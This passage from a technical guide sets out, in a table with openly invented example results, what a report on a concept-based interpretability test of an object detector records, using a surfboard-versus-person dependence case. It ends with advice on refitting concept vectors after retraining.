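A report should let someone else repeat the test and see which conclusion it supports. The right-hand column shows possible entries for the surfboard, using invented results:

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement under test and the limit, both fixed beforehand | Removing a surfboard loses fewer than 1% of "person" detections |
| Model version | Exact weights, software, input size and score threshold | Detector 4.2, threshold 0.5 |
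| Concept data | Sources, numbers, negatives, and how the images were divided | 300 boards; 300 beaches with people but no boards; separate videos for fitting and testing |
| Layer | The choice, the reason for it, and the layers rejected | Earliest of three layers that passed |
| Vector checks | Accuracy or IoU on new images, stability, similarity to related concepts | Accuracy 91%; clearly distinct from "sea" |
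| Starting output | Box, class and score | One "person" score per map |
| Backward pass | LRP rules, concept filter, length of the vector | Channel-by-channel multiplication; length 1 |
| Controls | Every control, including failed ones | 19 random vectors; beaches without boards; a different class |
| Sample | How the tester chose the pictures, and how many they discarded | 200 random detections; 31 discarded because the board covered the person |
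| Result | Counts, rates and intervals, with the control edit | 12 of 200 lost, or 6% (3.5% to 10.2%); 4 lost in the control |
| Conclusion | Defect, use without dependence, or no dependence found | Defect: the limit of 1% is exceeded |

Any change to the model's weights requires a new report. Retraining can move a concept to a different direction, so an old vector may give a blank map on the new version even if the fault is still there. The tester should refit the vector and repeat the checks on it, then run the same edited pictures through the new detector. The edited pictures don't depend on the vector or the weights, so they are the easiest part of the test to reuse.
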